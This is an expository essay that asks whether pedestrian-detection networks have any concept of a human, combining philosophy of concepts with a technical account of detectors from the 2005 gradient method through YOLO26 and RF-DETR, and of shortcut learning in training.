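# How image classifiers recognise pedestrians, and whether they have any concept of a human

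## The claim, and what a concept of a human would involve

Pedestrian detection is the task of finding people on foot in camera images. Carmakers use it in emergency braking and self-driving systems. It raises the question of whether such a program has any concept of what a person is, though engineers can usually ignore this. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher and humour blogger, answered no in her 2019 TED talk, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*. She said that "today's AI" can identify a pedestrian in a picture, but that its concept of the pedestrian is only "a collection of lines and textures and things" and that it "doesn't know what a human actually is".

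In Amara's transcript of the talk, the remark comes less than two minutes in, just after Shane has compared the computing power of current AI to that of an earthworm, or at most a honeybee. She uses it to make the practical point that an AI system does what its makers literally asked for, which may differ from what they wanted. In one of her examples, researchers trained a system to identify a tench, then checked which part of the picture it was using and found that it was looking at human fingers. The tench is a trophy fish, and many of the training photographs showed someone holding one.

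Shane limited her claim to the systems of her day, and she closed the talk by urging people to work with the AI "that we actually have". A 2026 model that answers questions about pedestrians correctly therefore does not refute her. For the same reason, a 2019 detector's failure to detect a person in a wheelchair does not prove anything about systems in 2026.

She also made two claims in one breath. One concerns materials: the system works from lines and textures. The other concerns knowledge: the system has no idea what a human is. The knowledge claim does not follow from the claim about materials, because human vision starts from much the same materials. The early regions of the mammalian visual cortex respond to contrast and edges, and only later regions respond to whole figures. If starting from lines ruled out a concept of a human, people would not have one either. (The words "and things"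 also leave room for almost any visual property, which makes the claim about materials hard to refute as it stands.)

### From a photograph to a score

A street photograph might show a woman in a denim jacket standing at the kerb, looking at her phone. A child is visible from the chest up behind the bonnet of a parked van, and a life-size poster of a runner is on the side of a bus shelter.

A computer represents this photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the intensity of red, green and blue. A classifier takes in the grid and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as 0.7 for "street", 0.2 for "bus stop" and almost nothing for "tench". It doesn't give locations, whereas a detector returns a set of rectangles, each with a label and a score. On this photograph, a good detector would put one rectangle around the woman and another around the visible part of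 the child. A worse one might also put one around the runner on the poster. Cars need detectors because they have to brake for a person in a particular place, but Shane's phrase covers both kinds of program.

Features are quantities that the program computes from the pixels and uses to reach its score. The weave of the denim jacket is a texture, a fine pattern that repeats across a surface. The curve of the woman's shoulder is a local shape, made up of edges and contours within a small part of the image. Her overall outline, with the head above the trunk and the trunk above the legs, is her global shape. The phrase "lines and textures" describes the denim and the shoulder well enough, but it fits global shape less well. Even so, a complete outline is still only a fact about how somebody looks.

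Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians from labelled examples, without writing down what a person looks like. They collect photographs in which human annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian, run the network on them, and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. After each batch of photographs, a procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss. Training repeats this step many times. Nothing in the process refers to bodies, intentions or lives, but that leaves open whether a network might come to represent any of these because doing so helps it predict the boxes.

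Three designs come up repeatedly. A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, layer after layer, so a filter for vertical edges works on both the lamp post and the woman's sleeve. This design dominated image recognition when Shane gave her talk. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so the pixels around the child's face can affect how the network processes the van. It came into wide use only after 2019. A vision-language model learns from images and text together. It can match a picture to a caption or answer a question about it, such as whether the runner at the bus shelter is a real person, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels.

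### What kind of thing a concept is

Concepts are "the building blocks of thoughts", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), and people use them to sort things, draw inferences, remember, learn and decide. There is little agreement about what they are. Some philosophers take a concept to be a representation in the mind, something like a word in an internal language. This is now the standard view in cognitive science, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Others take a concept to be an ability, so that having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. A third group identifies concepts with abstract meanings, which exist whether or not anyone has grasped them.

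Whether a concept is an ability or an internal representation affects what would count as evidence that a detector has one. If it is an ability, testing what the detector can do tests for the concept directly. If it is an internal representation, behaviour is only indirect evidence, and someone has to examine the network to find out what produces that behaviour. Two systems could draw identical boxes on every photograph in a test set and still differ in what they represent.

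People also disagree about how much someone must be able to do, or to represent, to have a concept. This dispute matters more for Shane's claim, because the same detector can meet a modest standard but fail a demanding one.

### The demanding view: recombination and explanation

In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed one demanding standard, called the generality constraint. Under it, anyone who can think that a particular thing a has a property F must also be able to think that another thing b has F, and that a has another property G. *The generality of particular thought*, an essay that argues against a strong version of the constraint and for a weak one, adds that the other things and properties need only come from "some reasonable range", so nobody has to be able to think every grammatical combination.

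Suppose somebody can think that the woman at the kerb is distracted, but cannot think that the child is distracted or that the woman is cold. This person seems to have a single unstructured reaction to one kind of scene, rather than a thought about the woman and a separate notion of being distracted.

A detector meets the constraint only in a limited sense. It can label any rectangle in the image "pedestrian", which resembles "b is F", and it can label the same rectangle "cyclist" or "car", which resembles "a is G". But it can apply only the properties on its label list, which doesn't include "distracted", and it applies them to a region of one picture, which may not amount to a woman at all. Recombination is also at most a necessary condition for having concepts, because a program that joins names to adjectives at random can produce every combination without thinking any of them.

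Developmental psychology offers another demanding standard. On the view known as the theory theory, a concept is part of an explanatory theory, much as a scientific term is, and sorting things resembles reasoning from that theory. In a standard test case, a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon. Most adults say it is still a dog, and so do children. According to theory theorists, even children have a rudimentary theory of biology in which being a dog depends on hidden properties, so they don't go by the animal's appearance. Judgements about people follow the same pattern, since we count a man in a bear costume as a person but not a shop-window dummy in a coat.

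Susan Carey, a Harvard psychologist, has done much of the research behind this tradition. Her *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) bears almost directly on Shane's "lines and textures". Carey argues that nobody can express the meaning of words such as "cause", "seven" or "dog" in terms of perceptual features. Even the features that people list for a familiar category turn out not to be perceptual. People say that birds fly, lay eggs and nest in trees, and many of these notions are as abstract as the notion of a bird. For pedestrians, the list would include walking, having somewhere to go and perhaps not having seen the car, none of which is a texture.

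The label "theory theory" oversimplifies Carey's position. She argues that infants start with core cognition, a set of innate systems for representing objects, agents and numbers. These systems resemble perception in several ways but already have conceptual content. In *Science and Core Knowledge*, Carey and Spelke accept that children's thinking and scientific theories help explain each other, but they give a different account of where children begin.

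Carey calls these early representations conceptual for two reasons. They do not reduce to a vocabulary of locations, paths, shapes and colours, and they have a rich role in the rest of the mind. For example, an infant who has watched crackers go into two buckets keeps a model of each bucket in working memory and uses these models to choose which bucket to crawl to. Neither criterion requires language or adult knowledge. Since Carey finds that babies meet this standard, a detector's failure to meet it would be more telling.

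### The modest view: sorting as abstraction

On the modest view, a system that reliably sorts things across varied appearances already has a concept, or at least the core of one. This view draws on prototype theory in psychology, according to which a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties the concept encodes. The concept needs no definition, and its members need not all share any single property. The theory explains why people judge an apple to be a more typical fruit than a plum, and why they confirm that an apple is a fruit more quickly than that a plum is.

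*Empiricism without Magic* (2018), by Cameron Buckner, a philosopher then at the University of Houston, applies the modest view to image recognition in the most detail. Buckner starts from a puzzle in John Locke. The general idea of a triangle has to cover both equilateral and non-equilateral triangles, so how can anybody form it from particular triangles whose properties contradict one another? George Berkeley mocked Locke for seeming to describe a single mental image with inconsistent properties. Buckner thinks deep convolutional networks show a sensible way to read Locke.

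Any recogniser must cope with differences in size, position, rotation and so on that have no bearing on what the thing is, which computer-vision researchers call nuisance variation. A cat from the front may look more like a dog from the front than like the same cat from behind. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every feature the system can distinguish, so that images the system treats as similar are close together. At the level of pixels, the points for different categories are tangled together. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, three neuroscientists whom Buckner quotes, compare them to sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. To recognise objects, the system must find a series of transformations that unfolds the sheets until a simple boundary can separate them.

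The requirement can be written down. Let x₁ and x₂ be two images of pedestrians in different poses, let y be an image of a lamp post, and let φ(x) be the point to which the network has moved image x. The network needs

distance(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)) < distance(φ(x₁), φ(y)),

even where the raw pixels give the opposite order. Pedestrians do not have to become indistinguishable from one another. They only have to end up closer to each other than to the things with which the system might confuse them.

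In Buckner's account, image classifiers abstract by alternating two operations, convolution and pooling. Convolution slides a small filter across the image and gives a high value wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Pooling then takes the outputs of several neighbouring filters and passes on only the largest. If four of them give 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the next layer receives 0.9. This preserves the information that there is an edge in roughly that place but discards its exact position and angle. Later layers repeat both operations on the result, building angles from edges and figures from angles. This arithmetic provides a mechanism for Locke's "leaving out" of irrelevant detail, which no empiricist had managed to explain in that way.

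Buckner draws a definition of abstraction from this. For a given set of sorting tasks, one format of representation is more abstract than another if it better handles the nuisance variation that makes those tasks difficult. On this definition, abstraction comes in degrees, and a system has it only with respect to particular tasks.

Buckner's main example is the chair, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks once used to show what AI could not do. In the Pascal VOC 2012 collection, which has 11,530 training and validation images and 20 object classes, the chair was the hardest class. Buckner reports that various convolutional networks, including Faster R-CNN, still labelled chairs with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy. Those figures are old and far from perfect, but his argument depends only on the networks having found chairs of very different shapes in cluttered rooms without any definition of a chair.

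Buckner says the networks have "subjective category representations", which he presents as one component of intelligence that may need others. He does not attribute concepts to the networks in the full sense that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, which involves objective standards of correctness and agreement between thinkers. In a later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he defends a broader but still moderate empiricism, based on what deep learning has achieved. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on that book, describes him as now arguing that suitably built and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties.

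### What each side has against the other

Defenders of the demanding view can point to the thermometer, which responds reliably to temperature although nobody thinks it has a concept of heat. The philosopher Robert Brandom applies the comparison to animals, claiming that their representations do little more than discriminate and never enter into inference as concepts do. Applied to a detector, the objection is that Buckner has described a superb thermometer for pedestrians. However many layers the detector has, its output is still a response to a kind of input and plays no part in further inference within the system. The raccoon-dog case supports the same objection, because improving a system's judgement of similarity does not help where the right answer goes against similarity.

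Buckner himself raises a difficulty from engineering. Adding a small amount of carefully chosen noise to an image, invisible or nearly invisible to a person, can make a convolutional network misclassify the image with high confidence. These adversarial examples often also work on networks with other designs and training data. Buckner replies that he wants to explain how mammals sort natural scenes in general, and that a model can do this without matching human perception in every detail. That seems a fair defence of a scientific model, but it is less reassuring to anyone who hoped that the network distinguishes people from lamp posts on the same grounds as a person would.

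The modest side has a good objection to the theory theory, that it makes concepts too hard to share. If a concept gets its content from its place in a whole theory, then two people with different theories have different concepts. A surgeon, a four-year-old and somebody who believes in reincarnation hold very different beliefs about humans, yet all three can warn one another that there is a man in the road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' concern that, because people's beliefs differ and change, there may be no principled way to compare one person's concept with another's. One solution would be to separate the beliefs that fix a concept's meaning from other beliefs about the thing. Carey accepts that this distinction is needed and treats it as a challenge for psychologists. Until somebody makes it, a critic of AI can always respond to a passed test by asking for understanding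 of another part of the theory.

The thermometer comparison has a similar weakness, since nobody has said exactly which inferences distinguish a system with concepts from a thermometer. Some birds retrieve the most perishable of their hidden food first and move a cache when another bird has been watching. This behaviour is far more sophisticated than a thermometer's, and it involves no language.

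These exchanges rest on an empirical disagreement about learning. Carey wrote in 2011 that she knew of no learning mechanism that would let a creature without language build representations of objects, agents or causes from perceptual primitives. An infant might learn that a shape that vanishes behind an edge tends to reappear on the other side, but in her view that would be a regularity about shapes and would not include the notion of an object. Carey's *The Origin of Concepts* (2000) set out the psychologist Jean Mandler's case that no convincing argument from first principles shows that infants' representations are perceptual first and conceptual only later.

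Buckner proposes a general-purpose mechanism that learns categories from pixels. His categories are things like chairs, and he concedes that highly abstract properties such as number may need additional components. The concept of a human falls between the two, because it includes both a typical look, as with a chair, and agency, which is on Carey's list.

### Five abilities

These views yield five testable abilities, whereas "having a concept" is too vague to test by itself. None of the authors lists all five, and they would disagree about which matter.

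On the modest view, a system has a concept of a human if it can recognise people across changes of appearance. It should still classify a woman at the kerb as a pedestrian when she opens an umbrella, turns her back, crouches to tie a shoe or sits in a wheelchair. This is tolerance of nuisance variation in Buckner's sense. The demanding views require more than this ability, and they do not require its visual form, since a person who has been blind from birth has a concept of a human.

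Treating a person as one lasting body involves more than recognising her in a single photograph. When the woman steps behind the van and a woman comes out on the other side, a system with this ability represents one person throughout, including while she is out of view. Carey's account requires this ability because representing objects that persist is part of core cognition, and she reports evidence for it in infants of two months. Evans's constraint requires something close to it, because a thinker has to keep track of the same a to think that a is F and that a is G. A classifier that sorts still images could satisfy Buckner's requirements without this ability.

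To tell a person from a depiction, a system must treat the runner on the bus shelter poster differently from the woman beside it, although both have faces, legs and the right outline. The theory theory requires this ability because it holds that what a thing is can differ from how it looks, which is also why it counts the altered dog as a dog. The modest view does not require it, and being good at abstraction may even make it harder for a network. Buckner describes work in which researchers separated the content of an image from its artistic style. He reports their conjecture that this succeeds because the network already treats style as another nuisance to adjust for. A system that ignores the difference between a photographed person and a painted one will recognise more people, but it will also mistake more posters for people.

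Inferring what is not visible is the ability closest to what people ordinarily mean by knowing what a human is. For example, someone with this ability can infer that the child behind the van has legs, and that the woman with the phone may not have noticed the traffic but will probably turn round if somebody calls her name. The thermometer cannot make such inferences. The theory theory and Carey's second mark of conceptual content both require them, as does the version of the abilities view that includes drawing inferences as well as telling things apart. Buckner's argument about sorting does not address them.

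Evans's constraint implies that somebody who has the concept of a pedestrian can use it in new combinations. They can understand "a pedestrian carrying a door" or "the pedestrian who got off the last bus" on first hearing, and could pick out the right person in a picture. Prototype theories are known to have trouble explaining this ability. Philosophers point out that there is no prototype of chairs that somebody bought on a Wednesday, and that the typical pet fish is brightly coloured although neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is. A theorist who identifies concepts with prototypes must therefore explain how people combine concepts so easily, but one who claims only that sorting is the core of a concept can attribute combination to some other part of the mind.

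Passing and failing a test of these abilities are not equally strong evidence. Carey points out that an infant's success on a task supports the claim that a capacity is present, whereas failure is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the task may also require something else that the infant lacks. Similarly, a detector that misses the child behind the van may have had too few pixels to work with. But success should be treated with more suspicion in trained networks than in infants. The system in Shane's tench example could identify the fish, but it used fingers to do so. A detector that ignores the poster might likewise have learned that real people rarely have metal frames around them.

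### Why yes or no may be the wrong answer

Shane's flat no assumes, as a flat yes would, that the concept of a human is a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Philosophers of mind have not settled whether this is so. Laurence and Margolis hold that a single concept has several kinds of structure attached to it, for example a prototype for quick sorting and a theory for considered judgement. Daniel Weiskopf goes further and counts the prototype and the theory as separate concepts. On his view there is no single concept of a cat, only various cat-concepts used for different purposes, and people may differ in which ones they have. If he is right, a detector could have one human-concept and lack another, so the answer would depend on which concept is meant.

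Abilities also come in degrees. Someone who mistakes a shop-window dummy for a person in poor light still has the concept of a human, and missing one pedestrian in ten does not show that a detector has no concept of a pedestrian. It matters more whether the misses are random or happen whenever the person is unusual in some way that would not confuse a human observer.

The dispute is still about more than the word "concept". Whether a detector can tell a woman from a poster of one, or still represents her while she is behind a van, depends on the detector and not on how we define the word. The Stanford entry warns that giving each side its own numbered version of a disputed word can make almost any disagreement look verbal and hide real differences.

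Edouard Machery argues that psychologists should give up the word "concept" and talk instead about prototypes, theories and other specific kinds of representation. His critics find this excessive, and the word is too useful to lose. But his advice helps divide Shane's remark into claims that evidence can settle one at a time. The detectors of 2019 stored something like a prototype of how pedestrians look, but nothing like a theory of what humans are.

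## What a pedestrian detector computes and what its training rewards

The prototype inside a detector is a set of numbers. The best-known detector from before the era of neural networks has few enough of them to follow by hand. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) compared ways of describing an image and found that one based on the directions of edges separated people from everything else much better than earlier ones. Engineers have since replaced this method with networks that learn their own features, but it is a good starting point because every step is easy to interpret.

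### The gradient detector of 2005

The detector examines a window 64 pixels wide and 128 pixels high and produces one score for whether the window contains an upright person. It first measures how brightness changes around each pixel, by subtracting the brightness of the left-hand neighbour from that of the right-hand neighbour and then doing the same vertically. If the horizontal difference is 40 and the vertical difference is 30, the strength of the change is √(40² + 30²) = 50, and its direction is the angle whose tangent is 30/40, about 37 degrees. The edge runs at right angles to this direction. The strength is near zero in the middle of a plain coat and high on the border between a dark coat and a pale wall.

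The program then divides the window into cells of 8×8 pixels and summarises each cell in a histogram with nine bins. Each bin covers 20 degrees, and together they cover 180 degrees rather than 360, so a dark coat against a pale wall gives the same result as a pale coat against a dark wall. The bins are centred at 10, 30, 50 degrees and so on. The pixel at 37 degrees falls between two centres, so about 33 of its strength of 50 goes to the nearer bin, at 30 degrees, and about 17 to the bin at 50 degrees. The full method also shares each pixel's contribution among neighbouring cells, which this example leaves out.

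Once all 64 pixels have contributed, the nine totals record how much edge the cell contains at each angle, but not where in the cell it lies. Dalal and Triggs found that good results needed fine divisions of angle and relatively coarse divisions of position. A shoulder can therefore sit a few pixels higher without changing the totals much, whereas reversing its slope changes them a lot. The designers built in this tolerance of irrelevant shifts by hand.

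The program also reduces the effect of lighting. It groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2×2, each starting one cell along from the last, and divides the numbers in each block by their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares). If a cloud halves the contrast across a block, the numbers and their overall size both halve, so the result is almost unchanged.

This layout makes the final description 3,780 numbers long. The window is 64/8 = 8 cells wide and 128/8 = 16 cells high. A block two cells wide and two high fits in 7 positions across and 15 down, which makes 105 blocks. Each block holds four histograms of nine numbers, or 36 numbers, and 105 × 36 = 3,780.

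A linear support vector machine turns these numbers into a score. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₇₈₀x₃₇₈₀ + b.

Training on labelled windows sets the weights and the constant b so that windows with a person score above zero and the others score below, with as wide a gap as possible. To search a photograph, the program slides the window across it, computes a score at each position, and repeats the search on resized copies so that both near and distant people fit the window. Where several overlapping windows score highly, it keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes the rest, a step called non-maximum suppression.

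Since each weight belongs to a particular angle in a particular place, Dalal and Triggs could plot the weights as a picture. The detector relied mainly on silhouette contours, especially those of the head, shoulders and feet, and the most influential blocks were centred on the background just outside the body. Edges inside the body often lowered the score, especially vertical ones. Dalal and Triggs suggested that this keeps long vertical lines from triggering the template's head and leg parts. In the street photograph from the previous section, the woman's outline against the bus shelter would contribute far more to her score than the weave of her denim jacket.

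"Lines" therefore describes what this detector used much better than "textures" does. The weights together also form a rough upright figure, with a head in one place and feet in another, so the template includes some global shape. But that shape is rigid. Each number adds to the total independently of the others, so a strong match at the head and shoulders can make up for missing legs, and no weight can capture the fact that when one leg goes forward in a stride, the other goes back.

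### Features that training selected from a pool

For the next ten years, many of the best pedestrian detectors extended this approach. Researchers supplied a large pool of candidate features, computed from edges and colours, and a training procedure called boosting picked the ones that helped most. In a typical version, boosting produced 4,096 small decision trees, each of which compared up to three features with thresholds and added its vote to the score.

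Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2015), in *Filtered Channel Features for Pedestrian Detection*, tested whether building knowledge of the human body into a detector's filters helps. They compared filters based on a template of the human figure with plain checkerboard patterns and with random patterns. For each, they measured the miss rate, which is the share of people present that the detector fails to find, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels. On their validation videos, using the larger of two training sets, the miss rate was 26.6 per cent with 50 body-shaped filters, 28.2 per cent with 50 random filters and 24.4 per cent with 61 checkerboard filters.

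Training found the informative places by itself, so the filters did not need to resemble people. Zhang and colleagues report that the head, feet and upper torso provided most of the clues, and that the features for diagonal edges concentrated on the left and right shoulders. A much weaker detector relied on similar areas, so the stronger ones apparently extracted more information from the same parts of the body.

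Cao, Pang and Li (2015), in *Pedestrian Detection Inspired by Appearance Constancy and Shape Symmetry*, went the other way and designed features around two facts about pedestrians. Clothing tends to look uniform within the upper body or the legs, and a person standing upright is roughly symmetrical. One of their features takes a patch A towards the side of the window and a patch B further in at the same height, and subtracts one average from the other:

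f(A, B) = S_A/N_A − S_B/N_B,

where S is the sum of the pixel values in a patch and N is the number of pixels. If a patch of pale wall averages 150 and a patch of dark coat averages 60, the feature has the value 90.

Cao and colleagues' training procedure selected 2,297 of these side-to-inside comparisons, which they sorted by where the two patches fell on an average pedestrian. In 50.11 per cent, one patch lay on the background and the other on the person. Another 42.66 per cent compared the contour of the body with its inside, and the remaining 7.23 per cent did neither.

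These percentages cover only 2,297 of the full detector's 12,288 features, which is under a fifth. Another 1,393 measured symmetry, and the other 8,598 described single patches or pairs of adjacent ones, which Cao and colleagues did not sort this way. Some of those may well have responded to cloth or hair. The researchers had also designed the comparisons to run from the side of the body inwards, so it is unsurprising that most of them crossed the body's edge. Nor do the percentages show how much each feature contributed to the score. Still, the result fits what Dalal and Triggs saw in their weights, which was that the detector relied heavily on contrast between a figure and its surroundings.

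In both designs, only the engineers knew anything about people. Cao and colleagues knew that bodies are symmetrical and wrote a feature that measures symmetry, but the program only computed differences between patches.

### Detectors that learn their own features

The 2005 method begins with a subtraction, which is a small filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1. Dalal and Triggs chose those weights, whereas training sets the weights of every filter in a convolutional network. A filter in the first layer might cover 3×3 pixels in three colours, which gives it 27 weights. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier layers over increasingly large parts of the photograph, so a filter there can respond to a sloping edge above a vertical one, as at the top of an arm.

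Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. This step lets the effect of one feature depend on another. Without it, the whole stack would reduce to a single weighted sum, like the support vector machine's. With suitable training, a learned detector can therefore represent the relation between two legs in a stride, which the 2005 template could not.

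*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes YOLO26, a convolutional detector from the company Ultralytics. For an image of 640×640 pixels, its dense output has 8,400 locations, from three grids with points 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart (80×80 + 40×40 + 20×20 = 8,400). At each location, the network gives four numbers that fix a rectangle and one score for each class on its list. Neighbouring locations often produce nearly the same rectangle around the same person, so this output needs non-maximum suppression to remove the duplicates. By default, YOLO26 uses a second output branch, which is trained to give one rectangle per object and returns at most 300 rectangles.

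The loss has one part for the boxes and one for the labels. The box part typically depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the annotator's. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the prediction is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The overlap is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6, and a common form of the box loss is 1 minus the overlap, which here is 0.4.

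The usual loss for labels is cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct answer a probability p, the loss is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.693 when p is 0.5, and 2.303 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Detectors often use weighted variants, which also depend on the output and the annotation.

An annotated person affects the loss only if the training program matches her to some location. Jocher and colleagues point out that a very small box may contain no grid point. Under the matching method that YOLO26 inherited, an annotated pedestrian far down the street could then contribute nothing to training. They enlarge such boxes during matching but keep the original box as the training target.

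### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

Carmakers seldom publish the networks in their vehicles, so published general-purpose detectors are the best available guide to current designs. Convolutional detectors remain common. Jocher and colleagues call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry, though they develop it and so have an interest in the claim.

The main alternative descends from a 2020 design called DETR and uses a transformer. The network produces a fixed number of candidate boxes. During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated object with exactly one candidate, and the loss trains the network to label the rest "no object". This removes the need for non-maximum suppression. RT-DETR, D-FINE, DEIM and RF-DETR are fast versions of this design. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model was the first real-time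 detector to exceed 60 points of average precision on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. *YOLO26* (2026), a separate analysis of the Ultralytics model, puts the same RF-DETR model at 59.9. Both figures are averages over 80 object classes, of which people are only one, so neither measures how well the model finds pedestrians.

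Unlike the detectors of 2005 and 2015, RF-DETR starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta had already trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. That training rewarded the network for producing consistent descriptions of different views of the same image. Robinson and colleagues then trained the detector on labelled boxes. Many of its features may therefore owe little to anyone's definition of a pedestrian.

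A third design, open-vocabulary detection, drops the fixed set of labels. In YOLOE-26, a version of YOLO26, a text encoder turns a word such as "pedestrian" into a list of numbers, and the detector produces a list of the same length for each location in the image. The score is higher when the two lists match more closely. Robinson and colleagues note that open-vocabulary detectors do very well on common categories, including pedestrians, without special training, but generalise poorly to kinds of object that were rare in their earlier training.

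A pedestrian detector is only one part of the software that drives a car. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part I* (Camara, Bellotto and colleagues, 2020) places detection near the bottom of a stack of programs. A detector might pass its probability to a program that recognises gestures, which passes its own estimates to a model of how the pedestrian will behave, and the car then computes its steering and speed. Tracking a person from moment to moment is another separate task. A detector that doesn't represent intentions could therefore be part of a system that does, although Camara and colleagues found the links between the lower and higher levels still thin in 2020.

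### The argument from training

The best general argument for Shane's view of detectors is that cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability a network gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.105, whether the network relied on a human outline, a patch of denim or the paving stones underneath. Two rules that give the same outputs on every training image therefore have the same loss, and the training data provide no reason to prefer one to the other.

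In a hypothetical small training set, every pedestrian is on a pavement. One rule responds to a full human outline, and another responds to a shoulder-shaped curve together with pavement. The table gives the probability of "pedestrian" under each rule.

| Image | Outline rule | Pavement-plus-shoulders rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: woman walking on the pavement | 0.9 | 0.9 | pedestrian |
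| Training: lamp post on the pavement | 0.1 | 0.1 | not a pedestrian |
| Training: car on the road | 0.1 | 0.1 | not a pedestrian |
| New: man halfway across the road | 0.9 | 0.1 | pedestrian |
| New: child on the pavement, legs hidden by a litter bin | 0.1 | 0.9 | pedestrian |

Both rules give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every training image, so both have an average loss of 0.105. For the man in the road, the outline rule's loss is still 0.105, but the pavement-plus-shoulders rule's loss is 2.303, and in a car the same mistake might injure someone. For the child behind the bin, the two losses are swapped. Most people would name a full outline as the proper basis for recognising a pedestrian, but the outline rule fails on an ordinary street scene, and neither rule amounts to knowing what a human is.

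More photographs help only if the rules give different answers on some of them. Suppose one training image in 10,000 shows somebody in the road and the rest are like those above. The outline rule then has the lower average loss, but only by (2.303 − 0.105)/10,000, or about 0.0002. Training favours it so slightly that other influences on what the network learns could easily matter more.

Cross-entropy also produces smaller updates as a network becomes more confident in the correct answer. For a yes-or-no label, the gradient with respect to the network's raw score on a positive example has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to "yes". That size is 0.5 when p is 0.5, 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a network has learned one good cue, training therefore does little to make it learn a second.

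### Shortcut learning

Researchers call this problem shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A benchmark's test images usually come from the same source as its training images. The pavement-plus-shoulders rule would score as well as the outline rule on such a test.

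Geirhos and colleagues' simplest demonstration used drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and did well on new drawings with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its performance fell to chance, because it had learned the positions. It could also have solved the original task by using shape or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers had to test it on images where position no longer predicted the label to find out which of the three rules it had learned.

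The same thing happens with real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognised cows on grass but failed when the cows were on a beach, and they cite an example from Shane's own blog in which a network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A more worrying case involved chest X-rays. A network appeared to detect pneumonia, but it had learned to tell which hospital an image came from, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. (Shane's tench, recognised by the fingers holding it, belongs in this company.)

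A network trained on photographs of pedestrians could similarly learn to rely on the background, since people on foot tend to appear near kerbs, crossings and shopfronts. Networks can also rely too heavily on part of the object itself, as when a classifier uses an animal's fur and largely ignores its outline. Geirhos and colleagues count that as a shortcut too, because the classifier treats one attribute of an animal as if it were the whole.

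Engineers often enlarge a training set by adding altered copies of its images, including copies turned upside down. Robinson and colleagues advise against these vertical flips for a person detector in a self-driving car, because a detector trained on upside-down people may report reflections in puddles as people. This sensible precaution keeps upside-down figures out of the training set without teaching the detector what a reflection is, so the detector may ignore reflections and also miss somebody who has fallen head first from a bicycle.

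### How far the argument reaches

The argument from training shows that a network can reach a low loss without a concept of a human, but it leaves open whether any given network has one. When two rules give equal loss, the training examples alone don't determine which one the network learns. A rule based on a rich representation of people is among those that fit the examples.

Geirhos and colleagues list four things that influence which rule a network learns: its design, the training data, the loss, and the procedure that adjusts the weights. Their star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer, so it could easily learn positions. They note that a convolutional network would have prevented this shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere. The same drawings and loss would then have led to a different rule.

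If the argument proved that detectors have no concepts, it would also prove that children have none. Natural selection acted on our ancestors' behaviour, and a parent who praises a toddler for saying "dog" is responding to the word. Neither selection nor praise depends directly on the representation behind the behaviour, yet children acquire concepts. Animals and people also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until researchers discovered that the animals were smelling the paint. Their reliance on smell in the maze does not show that rats cannot see.

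A defender of Shane can answer that children get far more than labels. They handle things, follow people around rooms and depend on other people to meet their needs, whereas a 2019 detector typically had photographs and boxes. That seems right to me as a claim about what is likely, but it depends on how much the training data contain, and it weakens as networks learn from more varied material.

The argument is stronger when applied to each of the five abilities separately, because the loss affects them very differently. It directly rewards recognising people across changes of appearance, to the extent that the training images vary and the annotators mark everyone. Even this depends heavily on how "pedestrian" is defined. Camara and colleagues define pedestrians as people who walk under their own power, which excludes wheelchair users. That definition suits the scope of their survey, but if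 annotators followed it, the loss would penalise a detector for putting a "pedestrian" box around a woman in a wheelchair.

Training rewards a detector for telling a person from a depiction only if the training set contains posters and the annotators left them unmarked. Even then, the detector can use any cue that separates the two. Training can also reward inference about hidden parts of the body. If a child is standing behind a van and annotators extend her box down to where her feet must be, a network lowers its loss by estimating the length of her hidden legs. It infers only the size of a rectangle, but that still goes beyond the visible pixels.

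Training on separate still images does not reward a detector for treating a person as one lasting body, because no annotation links the woman who walks behind a van with the same woman when she comes out. Training with a fixed list of labels also does not reward handling new combinations, although open-vocabulary training on varied phrases can reward some of them. A concept that supports these two abilities would have to arise as a by-product of learning something else, which is possible, but the training of a 2019 detector gives little reason to expect it.

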